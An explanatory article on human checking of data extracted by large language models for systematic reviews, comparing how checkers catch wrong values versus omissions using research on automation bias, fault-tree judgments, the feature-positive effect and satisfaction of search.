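# Errors of Omission and Commission When People Check Machine-Extracted Study Data

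## How extracted data are checked, and the two ways a check can fail

A systematic review gathers the studies on one question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and combines their findings by a method the reviewers set beforehand. The reviewers first copy the facts they need from each study report into a structured form, a step called data extraction. This work is slow, and people make many mistakes doing it. Some teams now have a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, fill in the form, and then have a person check it against the report.

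That person, the checker, can fail in two ways. The checker may accept a false value on the form even though the report contradicts it, or may not notice that the model never copied a result from the report. A missing result is plausibly harder to catch than a false value, since nothing on the screen points to it, but only evidence about how people behave can settle this.

### What reviewers take from a study

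*Chapter 5* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces reviews of medical evidence, sets out what an extraction form should hold. The form should cover the study's design, participants, treatments, funding and, above all, results. The chapter divides a single outcome into five parts: the domain (anxiety, for example), the instrument (the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale), the metric (the final score, or the change since the start), the way of summarising a group (a mean with its standard deviation) and the time of measurement.

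Reviewers want results for each group, outcome and time point, so the number of items grows quickly. A trial with two groups, three outcomes and two time points yields 12 means. Reviewers also need a standard deviation and a number of participants for each mean, which brings the total to 36 numbers. If they plan to compare men with women, they need the same 36 for each sex, or 72 more.

Reviewers can list the benefits they care about before reading the reports, but they cannot list every possible harm. Trial investigators often learn of harms through open-ended questions or from what participants mention unprompted, and Li, Higgins and Deeks point out that one trial may record "tiredness" where others record "fatigue" or "lethargy". Some publications include only the events that affected at least 5% of participants. An extraction form can therefore have a preset field for blood pressure at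 six months, but for harms it usually needs an open table where the extractor adds each one as they find it.

### From the prompt to the checked form

Cochrane asks for two people to extract outcome data independently, but teams short of time or money often have one person extract the data and another verify them. When a language model pre-fills the form, it takes the place of the person who extracts the data.

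The reviewers begin by turning their form into instructions for the model. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) gives a typical prompt. The model is to read the whole document, look for explicit information on each item in a list, and record what it finds. It is to write "not reported" if it finds nothing, and to calculate a missing number if it can do so from the others. In one example, the trial report gave the proportion of men, and the model subtracted to get the number of women. The answer was legitimate, but a checker who searched the report for that figure would not have found it.

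A person then checks the result. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for comparing the two methods on 100 trials in children, using a 70-item form for each trial. One team member prompts the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a second verifies its output against the same documents. Before each extraction, the team also looks for supplementary files with relevant data and uploads them by hand. This step matters because the model cannot extract data from files it has not been given.

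Covidence, a web platform for managing reviews, places a suggested value inside the field, and the reviewer must accept or reject it because the software never saves suggestions automatically. According to Covidence, the suggestions come from a Google Gemini model that receives the study's full-text PDF, and some include a supporting quotation. The fields include the inclusion criteria, the total sample size and the number of withdrawals. When the model has no suggestion, the field looks like any other empty box.

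The other tool is AIDE, a free program that Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues (2025) built for their own field and describe in *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education*. It shows the study report on the left of the screen and the model's answers on the right. A button beside each answer scrolls the report to the relevant page and, where available, displays the model's reasoning. A second button records the answer, after any edits. Some users asked for a way to record all the answers at once, but the developers refused because they want a person to approve each data point.

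This is a sensible precaution against false values, but its effect on missing values is less clear. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the time saved to the researcher's "not having to parse as much unnecessary text", but anything the model overlooked is in that text. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, found that reviewing the model's output took an average of 13 minutes per study, compared with 36 minutes for extraction by hand. With about a third of the time, the reviewers probably read less of each study, although the timings don't show which pages they read.

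### Errors of the machine and errors of the checker

Imagine a trial that compares an exercise programme with usual care in 200 people with knee pain. The reviewers want 50 items, all of which are in the trial report. A language model fills in 45 and gets 42 of those right.

Three of its entries are wrong. It gives the number of people analysed in the exercise group as 100, which is how many started; 91 finished. It copies a standard error into the field for the standard deviation. It also enters the mean age of the usual-care group as that of the exercise group. Each of these is a wrong value, meaning an item the machine extracted that disagrees with the study report. The term also covers invented values, which correspond to nothing in the report. Invented values seem to be rarer. When the customised ChatGPT that Sercombe and colleagues tested inserted false information, it had usually taken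 a real figure from another part of the paper, such as the starting sample size instead of the one at follow-up.

The other five items are machine omissions, which the reviewers wanted and the study reported but the machine did not extract. One is pain at twelve months, which appears only in a paragraph near the end of the results; the main table of the trial report gives pain at three months. The others are the result for participants over 65, the number of falls during exercise sessions (an adverse event reported in a supplementary table), the reasons for withdrawal, and the source of funding.

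How visible such a gap is depends on the form. If the reviewers made a box for pain at twelve months, the box will be empty, and an attentive checker may wonder why. Subgroup results are more likely to go in a table with one row per result, where an omission leaves no blank space. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), for example, a model extracted results from IPSOS, a lung cancer trial, in a single pass. The trial report groups patients by their level of PD-L1, a protein found on tumour cells, which gives 12 subgroup rows. The model left out 2 of the rows and made at least one error in 8. The 10 plausible rows that remained would look complete to a checker who did not know there should be 12.

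The falls are even harder to find. If nobody uploaded the supplement, the model never had the table, and a checker who opens only the main article won't see it either, however carefully they read.

A checker who reads the trial report, finds the missing twelve-month result and adds it has corrected a machine omission and made no error. The terms for checkers' own errors come from research on pilots and cockpit automation. In an omission error, a person fails to act on something, such as a result the machine missed, because the automation did not point it out. In a commission error, a person accepts wrong automated output, such as an incorrect extracted value, despite available evidence against it. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that both can result from automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of searching for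 and weighing information oneself.

An omission error is, by definition, caused by the automation, but that cause is hard to establish from a finished form. People also overlook results when they extract data without a machine, so an item missing from a checked form may be an oversight that would have happened anyway. To show that the automation caused omissions, one has to compare the checkers with people who did the same task unaided.

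The terms are also easy to confuse, because writers on extraction software use them for the software's own errors. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, conclude that language models mostly make "errors of omission rather than commission". This finding doesn't show how often a person checking the models' output would miss the omissions, because a very common type of machine error can still be easy to catch.

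Errors of omission differ from omission bias, which in moral psychology is the tendency to judge harm that someone causes by acting as worse than equal harm that someone allows by doing nothing. For example, a parent may refuse a vaccine with a small risk and accept a larger risk from the disease. Omission bias concerns blame and choice between known options, but the checker who misses the twelve-month result does not know that it exists.

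### When the form reads "not reported"

Suppose now that the model, following a prompt like Gartlehner's, wrongly writes "not reported" in the box for pain at twelve months. The checker sees this entry and has to accept or reject it, just as they would a wrong number.

Li, Higgins and Deeks advise reviewers to avoid questions that an extractor can leave blank, and to offer "not reported" and "cannot tell" as answers. These answers are useful because a blank could mean either that the extractor looked and found nothing or that they have not looked yet. A careful person enters "not reported" after searching the paper, but when a model enters it, the checker knows only that the model produced no value and cannot tell from the screen how thoroughly it read the paper.

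By the definitions above, a checker who accepts a false "not reported" makes a commission error, because the output is wrong and the evidence against it is in the report. The checker can see the false entry, as they can see a wrong value, but catching it takes the same work as catching an omission. A displayed mean age of 54 comes with a place to look, often a quotation, so the checker can confirm or refute it in a few seconds. No quotation can support a statement of absence. The checker has to go through the whole report, including the supplement, to confirm it, or find one passage that refutes it without knowing where that passage is.

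This was the most common error that Sercombe and colleagues saw in their 20 test studies, where the model wrote "not specified". In some of their cases, whether the model was wrong depends on how the review defined the item. The form required the size of the effect, but the paper gave only a p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if the treatment did nothing. Strictly, the effect size was missing, but reviewers can sometimes calculate the numbers they need from a p-value, and Li, Higgins and Deeks want them to collect it for that reason.

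A displayed value can also contain an omission. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak describe a model that listed a trial's inclusion criteria but left out "living independently". They classed this as an overgeneralised value, a subtype of what they call hallucination, though one could as easily call it a small omission. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, has a separate category for incomplete items. These choices affect whether an error counts as an omission or a commission, so a count of "omissions" means little unless one knows how the researchers classified partial answers and false "not reported" entries.

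### Recall and precision

Precision and recall measure how good an extraction is. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct. Recall is the share of wanted items in the report that were extracted correctly. Computing either requires a reference standard, which is a list of the correct items used to score the extraction.

The reference standard for the knee trial has 50 items. The model extracted 45 and got 42 right, so its precision is 42/45, or 93%, and its recall is 42/50, or 84%. The three wrong values lower both fractions, while the five omissions lower only recall.

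Now let a checker compare every displayed value with the trial report, correct all three mistakes, and look no further.

| State of the form | Correct | Wrong | Absent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model filled it in | 42 | 3 | 5 | 93% | 84% |
| After the checker corrects every displayed error | 45 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 90% |
| After a search of the whole report as well | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

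In the middle row, the form contains no errors and the checker could truthfully report having verified every entry, but the form has only 45 of the 50 items. Checking the displayed values more carefully cannot raise recall above 90%, because that limit depends only on how many items the model displayed. If the review's main question is whether exercise still helps after a year, the form is useless for answering it, even without errors.

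The fractions depend on the scoring rules. If the model had also invented values for two things that the trial never reported, precision would fall to 42/47, or 89%, and recall would not change. If it had written "not reported" in all five gaps, and the scorer counted those entries as extracted items, precision would be 42/50, the same as recall. The protocol for the trials in children counts a wrong value for something the study does report as a "false negative", alongside the omissions, and uses "false positive" only for items that the study does not contain. Under that rule, the usual formula would give the knee trial a precision of 42/42, or 100%, even though three of the extracted values are wrong.

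A rule of this kind probably lies behind a striking published result. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, scored forms that Claude had filled in and a person had then checked, in six working reviews. They report a precision (positive predictive value) of 99.2% and a recall (sensitivity) of 89.4%. The breakdown that Gartlehner presented for the same study puts missed data at 5.5% of items, misallocated data at 1.8%, fabricated data at 0.8% and faulty calculations at 0.7%. The last three are wrong values and total 3.3%, too many for a precision of 99.2% in the plain sense. The figures roughly agree if only the fabricated values counted against precision and the other errors counted against recall. On that reading, missing items were still the largest group of errors to survive the check, about five in eight,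 but the checkers also let through a fair number of wrong values. The study therefore fits the middle row of the table, with almost nothing wrong and a tenth of the data missing, less well than its reported precision and recall suggest.

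## Why missing items are hard to notice: theory and laboratory psychology

Missing items were the largest group of errors to survive the checks in Gartlehner and colleagues' six reviews. This doesn't prove that missing items are harder to catch than wrong values, but older psychology research offers reasons to expect it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people respond to absent things and when they give up a search. Their experiments did not involve data extraction, so how far the results apply depends on how closely a checker's work resembles the laboratory task.

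### Looking up a value and searching for a gap

To verify a displayed value, such as a mean age of 54, the checker starts from the form, finds the number in the report, and makes sure it belongs to the right group. The checker knows what to look for and when to stop. The work grows with the number of entries on the form and depends little on the length of the report.

A checker can look up a value and still miss an error. If the model copied 54 from the wrong column, a checker who reads only the sentence the software highlights will find 54 there and approve it.

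To find a machine omission, the checker has to work in the opposite direction, from the report to the form. They read every paragraph, table and footnote in the report and its supplements, recognise when one contains something the review needs, and then search the form for it. They don't know what the missing item is, or whether there is one. If they finish without finding an omission, they can't tell from that result whether the form is complete or they searched carelessly and missed something.

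Visual search experiments, in which people look for objects on a screen, show that people miss more targets when they don't know exactly what to look for. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, twelve observers looked for some targets that were specific objects and others that could be any member of a category. When a display held a single target, they missed 3.6% of the specific ones and 36.6% of the categorical ones, although the categorical searches took only a little longer. The researchers meant the task as a model of incidental findings in radiology, which are abnormalities the radiologist was not asked to look for. For a checker, "pain at twelve months in the exercise group" is close to a specific target, while "any adverse event" is a category. The gap is probably not tenfold for checkers, because they have time to reread a page, whereas the observers nearly always responded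 within seven seconds.

### Judging whether a list is complete

A checker who thinks the form is complete has little reason to read the whole report. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published experiments on how well people notice that something is missing from a list, using a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design and the results.

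The diagram was a fault tree, which engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. The full version had six main branches, each with a list of more specific faults, and a seventh called "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. One group saw the full tree, while two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. Every group's instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

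If the students who saw a pruned tree had accounted for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The full-tree group's estimates show how large that category should have been.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
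| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" if students had allowed for the removed branches | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who could see the branches missing from the first pruned tree assigned them 39 percentage points. Students who couldn't see them added only about 6 points to "all other problems", or 16% of the missing amount, and distributed the rest among the remaining branches. With the second pruned tree, students added 28% of the missing amount to "all other problems". A further study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason.

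The researchers then gave the task to professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw the first pruned tree. The second group put "all other problems" at 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. This seems a little harsh, because by the same calculation as before, the mechanics made up for 41% of the loss, compared with the students' 16%, although with groups this small the difference could be partly luck.

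Later work supports the milder reading. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they too failed to adjust completely for the missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested competing explanations and attributed much of this failure to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The branches on the page bring many more examples to mind than the missing ones do. Ambiguity also contributed, since people can't always tell which category a cause belongs to. For example, someone unsure where to put a flat battery caused by a faulty alternator may put it under a branch that is still there.

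A pre-filled form resembles a pruned tree. The checker sees 45 plausible entries and has to imagine the rest, and if they make the same mistake as the students, they will think very little is missing. But the students were estimating from memory, whereas the checker can consult the trial report. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a checker would search than about whether the search would succeed. It also gives little reason to expect general warnings to help, because the students had read that the list was probably incomplete and still gave the gap far too little weight.

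### Learning from what is absent

People are slower to learn from the absence of something than from its presence. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and Jenkins and Sainsbury first observed it in pigeons in 1969. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes the standard demonstration in humans, a 1980 experiment by Newman and colleagues. Participants saw cards with four symbols on them, guessed whether each card was "good", and then learned whether they were right. A card was good if it had a triangle for one group, and if it had no triangle for the other. The first group needed an average of 17.8 cards to discover the rule, and the second needed 62.9.

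In theory both groups had equally good information, because the triangle predicted the answer perfectly whether it was present or absent. One explanation is that people only have to recognise a symbol that is on the card, but have to recall a missing one from earlier cards, and the number of things a card doesn't show is unlimited. This explanation would fit machine omissions well, but Rassin points out that nobody has tested it or the competing explanations.

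The size of the effect depends considerably on the task. Richardson and Massel (1982), whose work Rassin also summarises, had the same people look for both kinds of rule. Participants took 39 trials to discover a rule based on presence and 59 to discover one based on absence. The difference disappeared when people learned a rule based on a symbol's presence before one based on the same symbol's absence. Practice may explain some of this. The result also fits the idea that the hard part is thinking of the symbol at all, because participants already had it in mind by the second task.

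Rassin's own test produced a much smaller effect. He gave 82 students ten puzzles, each with ten rows of symbols on a single page, and asked what predicted the appearance of a cat. In five puzzles the cat appeared when a certain symbol was present, and in the other five when one was absent. The students solved an average of 2.93 of the first kind and 2.52 of the second. Only 40% did better on the first kind, and 20% did better on the second. The effect may have been smaller because the students could compare all the rows at once, instead of seeing cards one at a time. When another 66 students took the test twice, five weeks apart, their two scores correlated at only 0.34, so the test would be a poor way to choose checkers who are good at noticing gaps.

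In an earlier experiment, Rassin (2014, *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*) reduced the effect by telling participants that the solution might lie in something being absent. The warning to the fault-tree students did much less, though the two tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Rassin's participants kept working on a puzzle until they had an answer, so they could use the hint immediately. The fault-tree students could write down a figure for "all other problems" without thinking of any cause that belonged there.

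None of these participants had to compare a document with a copy of it, as a checker does. Experiments on added and deleted items come closer to that task. In one, adults saw two versions of a dinner place setting, one with 15 items and the other with 9, and tried to identify the six items that differed. They identified more of them when the items had been added than when they had been deleted. Visual search has a similar asymmetry. People find a circle with a line through it equally fast among many plain circles or few, but they take longer to find a plain circle among circles with lines as the number of circles grows. An invented value on a pre-filled form is an addition to what the report contains, and a machine omission is a deletion. If checkers behave like these participants, they will notice invented values more readily than omissions, even when they look at both documents equally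 hard.

### When people stop searching

Radiologists have known for decades that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another. They call this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the first discovery satisfies the searcher, who then stops. Many psychologists prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. According to *Great expectations*, earlier research found the effect in both professional and non-professional searchers.

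Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested whether people miss a hard target more often when an easy one is also present. They hid faint faces in pictures of forests, placing one face where it stood out and another where it blended in. They made two more versions of each picture by removing one face or the other, so the hard face was identical whether it appeared alone or with the easy one. Sixty people with no training in radiology looked for the faces, knowing that a picture could contain none, one or two. They found the easy face 95% of the time. They found the hard face in 58.3% of the pictures where it was alone and in 48.1% of those that also contained the easy face.

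Many earlier studies exaggerated the subsequent search miss effect because they looked only at trials where the searcher found the easy target first, and measured how often the searcher then found the hard one. This leaves out the trials where the searcher found the hard target first, which are the ones where it was easiest to see. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that this calculation can produce an effect where there is none. When they corrected for this bias in two of their own data sets, the modest effects in both were no longer statistically significant.

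Their correction works out how often the searcher should find the hard target after the easy one if the first discovery does no harm. Let *p* be the share of hard targets that people find when these appear alone. Let *q* be the share of successful double searches in which the easy target came first. The expected rate is

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

For the forest pictures, *p* was 0.583. People found both faces in 46.7% of the two-face pictures, and found the easy one first in 41.1%, so *q* was about 0.88. The formula gives roughly 55%, and Hollingworth and colleagues calculated 55.4% from each participant's results. The actual rate was 46.2%. The correction therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent loss, leaving a drop of 9 percentage points.

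Researchers disagree about whether people miss second targets because they stop searching too soon. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* rejects that explanation, citing work by Berbaum and colleagues. In one of Berbaum's experiments, radiologists missed more of the original abnormalities in chest X-rays when a conspicuous nodule had been added, yet spent about as long on each image. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) reviewed the work in radiology and cognitive science in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, and Hollingworth and colleagues read their review as finding better support for two other causes. Finding the first target may bias the searcher toward similar targets, or it may take up mental resources needed for the rest of the search.

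The forest experiment gives new support to the original theory. When people found the easy face but missed the hard one, they searched for an average of 12.8 seconds, excluding the time they spent reporting what they had found. When they missed a hard face that was alone in the picture, they searched for 16.5 seconds. Participants differed widely in how long they continued after finding an easy face, from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. Those who searched longer found more of the hard faces in two-face pictures (a correlation of 0.54), and the presence of an easy face reduced their detection of hard faces less. These results do not prove that stopping early causes the misses, since more careful people may both look longer and see more. Eighteen radiologists who did a shorter version of the experiment also missed more hard faces when an easy one was present, but the researchers had calculated that they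 needed 40 participants and treat this result as supplementary.

A checker who corrects two wrong values may similarly feel they have checked enough and not read the rest of the report. It is just as easy to imagine that someone who finds two mistakes on the first page may stop trusting the form and read everything. The participants in the forest experiment had no such reason for suspicion, because they could not judge from one face how carefully someone had prepared the picture.

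People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in 2005. People searching a series of displays missed a much larger share of the targets when only about one display in a hundred contained one than when half did. A likely reason is that people learn to give up sooner after repeatedly finding nothing. Baggage screening is a practical example, since almost every bag is harmless.

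If a model leaves something out of one form in twenty, the checker will typically read many reports in full without finding an omission, and might naturally start skimming. Better models could therefore make people worse at checking, although the same would presumably happen with wrong values once those became rare.

### What reviewers know that the participants did not

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers with no special knowledge, and displays that take seconds to examine. Reviewers know their subject, so someone who has read thirty trials of exercise for knee pain will expect a result for physical function and may notice that the form has none. The mechanics' results suggest that such knowledge helps but does not solve the problem. However, the mechanics had to judge the missing causes of a breakdown in general, which is probably harder than noticing that one familiar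 outcome is absent from one trial.

Reviewers also often have a protocol, the plan they write before the review begins, which may list the outcomes and time points they want. With the protocol open, a checker can look in the report for a named item, such as pain at twelve months, without having to think of it unprompted. The item is then a specific target, much like the objects in *How did I miss that?*. The checker still has no clear point at which to stop searching, because a result that isn't in the main table may be in the supplement.

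The protocol is less useful for items that reviewers could not specify in advance, most clearly unexpected harms but also unplanned subgroup results. For these, the checker has to look for any member of a category in a document that may be incomplete. The laboratory findings probably apply best to this kind of search, and less well to the main outcomes of a review with a detailed protocol. We can't estimate the size of that difference from the experiments, because no participant in them read a trial report.

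### Counting the errors that remain

A simple formula keeps the machine's errors apart from the checker's. Let *W* be the number of wrong values on the form before anyone checks it, and *M* the number of machine omissions. Let *d*<sub>w</sub> be the chance that the checker catches a given wrong value, and *d*<sub>m</sub> the chance that they catch a given omission. On average, the number of errors left after the check is

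*W*(1 − *d*<sub>w</sub>) + *M*(1 − *d*<sub>m</sub>)

The first part of the formula counts the wrong values that remain after checking, and the second counts the omissions that remain. The form for the knee trial had three wrong values and five omissions, so *W* = 3 and *M* = 5. The chances in this table of catching each kind of error are assumptions chosen only to show how the formula behaves.

| Assumed *d*<sub>w</sub> | Assumed *d*<sub>m</sub> | Wrong values left | Omissions left | Total |
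|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Suppose an extraction contains five omissions and three wrong values, and a checker has a 0.3 chance of catching each omission and a 0.8 chance of catching each wrong value. On average, 3.5 omissions and 0.6 wrong values remain after the check, so omissions rise from five in eight errors to about 85% of them. Perfect checking of the displayed values would remove only another 0.6 errors. Raising the chance of catching an omission from 0.3 to 0.42 would remove just as many.

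In the second row, the checker catches both kinds of error equally well, but omissions still outnumber wrong values in the finished form because the model made more of them. Researchers therefore can't tell which kind is harder to catch just by counting the errors in checked forms. They also need to know what was wrong with the forms before the check.

A single value of *d*<sub>m</sub> hides the fact that some omissions are easier to catch than others. Suppose the protocol lists three of the five missing items, and the checker has a 0.6 chance of catching each of those but only a 0.1 chance of catching each of the other two. On average, 3.0 omissions remain, and 1.8 of those are items the protocol didn't list. The formula also leaves out correct values that the checker changes to wrong ones, and a false "not reported" would need its own probability of being caught.

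The formula also limits how far less careful checking can cancel out the benefit of a better model. Suppose a new model leaves out four items where the old one left out five, and the checker relaxes because omissions are now rarer, so *d*<sub>m</sub> falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Then 3.6 omissions survive, slightly more than the 3.5 before. If the new model leaves out only one item, fewer omissions survive than before, even if the checker never catches it.

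People also overlook results when they fill in a blank form, so a low *d*<sub>m</sub> would not by itself be evidence of automation bias. Attention-based accounts of that bias also predict that people look less at everything else when they have a machine's output in front of them.

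## Cockpit simulator experiments on automation bias

In the 1990s, psychologists studying airline cockpits compared people who had an automated aid with people who did the same task without one. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago were publishing together on the subject by 1994. Airlines had introduced cockpit computers partly to reduce human error, but Mosier and Skitka suspected that the computers also led to new kinds of error, because crews relied on them to do some of the watching and deciding.

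They called this tendency automation bias and divided the resulting errors into errors of omission and commission. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka counts it as a commission error when people follow the aid without looking at the other information, and also when they look at that information but disregard it. These two failures may need different remedies.

### Students with and without an aid

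In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. The participants were 80 undergraduates. Their main task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch gauges and a map on the same screen, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. If a participant didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. There were 100 gauge and map events over eight flights, each a little more than eight minutes long.

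Half of the students had an on-screen aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid handled 88 events correctly, missed six, and gave a false instruction for the other six. The gauges or the map showed the missed events as usual and contradicted the false instructions.

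Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Both groups had the same gauges in front of them, so the difference of 38 percentage points is good evidence that the aid itself caused people to miss things. (Skitka's discussion of the results gives the aided students 65% accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six leaves 59%.)

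The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
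| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is the unaided students' total minus the other two figures. It serves only as a baseline, because those students received no false instructions to follow.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it, because they responded correctly to many more of the ordinary events. The statement in the article's abstract that students without the aid outperformed those with it is true only of the events where the aid failed. A pre-filled form could similarly raise the total number of correct items while causing people to overlook some that they would have found by themselves.

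The scoring makes the unaided students look more vigilant than they were. On the six unprompted events, the researchers counted any response as noticing the event, even pressing the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, where the response had to be correct, the unaided students failed 18% of the time. But the same lenient rule applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

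The students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They knew it missed events and still failed to watch the gauges closely enough. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors of both kinds. In her summary, Skitka reports the opposite, but her correlations are with the estimated share of faults, so the more suspicious students did better.

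Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They gave these answers after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had just behaved rather than an attitude they already held.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

Students earning course credit may care less than pilots about missing a gauge reading. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment with pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated routes on which they could make errors of both omission and commission.

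Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), for which Skitka gave an interview, describes one of the simulator experiments. The pilots were flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400 when the engine alert system falsely indicated a fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots during their preparation that they could consult five other indicators of an engine fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

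The pilots therefore knew the right procedure but did not follow it. Review teams often state in their methods sections that a second person verified every value, but telling people to verify, and even their sincere belief in verification, is weak evidence that they checked.

A single false alarm can't give an error rate the way six false instructions per student can, and it doesn't show what the pilots would have done with less automation. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that comes closer to comparing levels of automation. In that study, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

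Professional pilots also missed events that the automation failed to announce, so experience did not protect them from omission errors either.

### Accountability, training and a second crew member

The researchers then tried to make people more careful. One approach was to make them accountable, so they expected to have to justify their performance to someone else. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this with two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* and reported a benefit among people who saw themselves as accountable.

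In the experiment with pilots, however, Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making some pilots accountable. Pilots who felt accountable did make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. A review leader who announces that she will audit the forms can't assume that the checkers will feel more responsible, or that feeling responsible will make them find more errors.

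Skitka's NASA report also describes an experiment on training and crew size, using the same simulator and 144 new students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with 48 crews of each kind. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. All students learned that the aid could be wrong. A third of the crews learned only that they *could* verify its instructions, another third learned that they *must*, and the remaining third learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent both. For half of all crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction.

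| Remedy | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining both kinds of error | No detectable effect | 2.59 out of 6, compared with 3.84 under the usual training |
| Telling students they must verify | No detectable effect | 3.31 out of 6, not reliably lower than 3.84 |
| Displaying "Verify" | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Adding a second person | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

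Only the explanation of both errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal article on student crews, reports the same result. A likely reason is that a false instruction reminds people of the warning, so they check the gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts them to check, so they have to keep watching all the time.

Another possible explanation is that the students made an average of only 1.85 omission errors, and about half made none, so training had less room to improve their performance. With 32 crews in each training group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

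The second crew member's failure seems discouraging for reviewers, who rely heavily on having two people, but these co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through while they watched the screen. Each could also leave some of the watching to the pilot, and research on "social loafing" has found that people often put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three, watching for brief flashes on a screen, made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

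Both members of a crew also received the same prompts from the same aid. When two reviewers extract data independently, neither sees the other's form, so one can find what the other overlooked. The crew experiment is therefore poor evidence against independent extraction, and is more relevant to a team that adds a second person to check the same pre-filled form.

### Attention as a common cause

An omission error in the simulator is a failure to watch the gauges. Commission errors are harder to explain, since a person might follow a false instruction without looking at the gauges, or look at them and believe the computer instead. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by asking 70 students to imagine a flight in which the computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would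 turn off. They made 18 such choices, which varied in the levels of reliability and the distance to the nearest airport.

Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students showed no overall preference for the computer. Most chose whichever source was more reliable, although some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. She concluded that people who follow false instructions in the simulator probably fail to check the other information. The scenario was also relevant to a rival explanation, that people under uncertainty prefer doing something to doing nothing. Both sources recommended an action here, and the bias did not appear.

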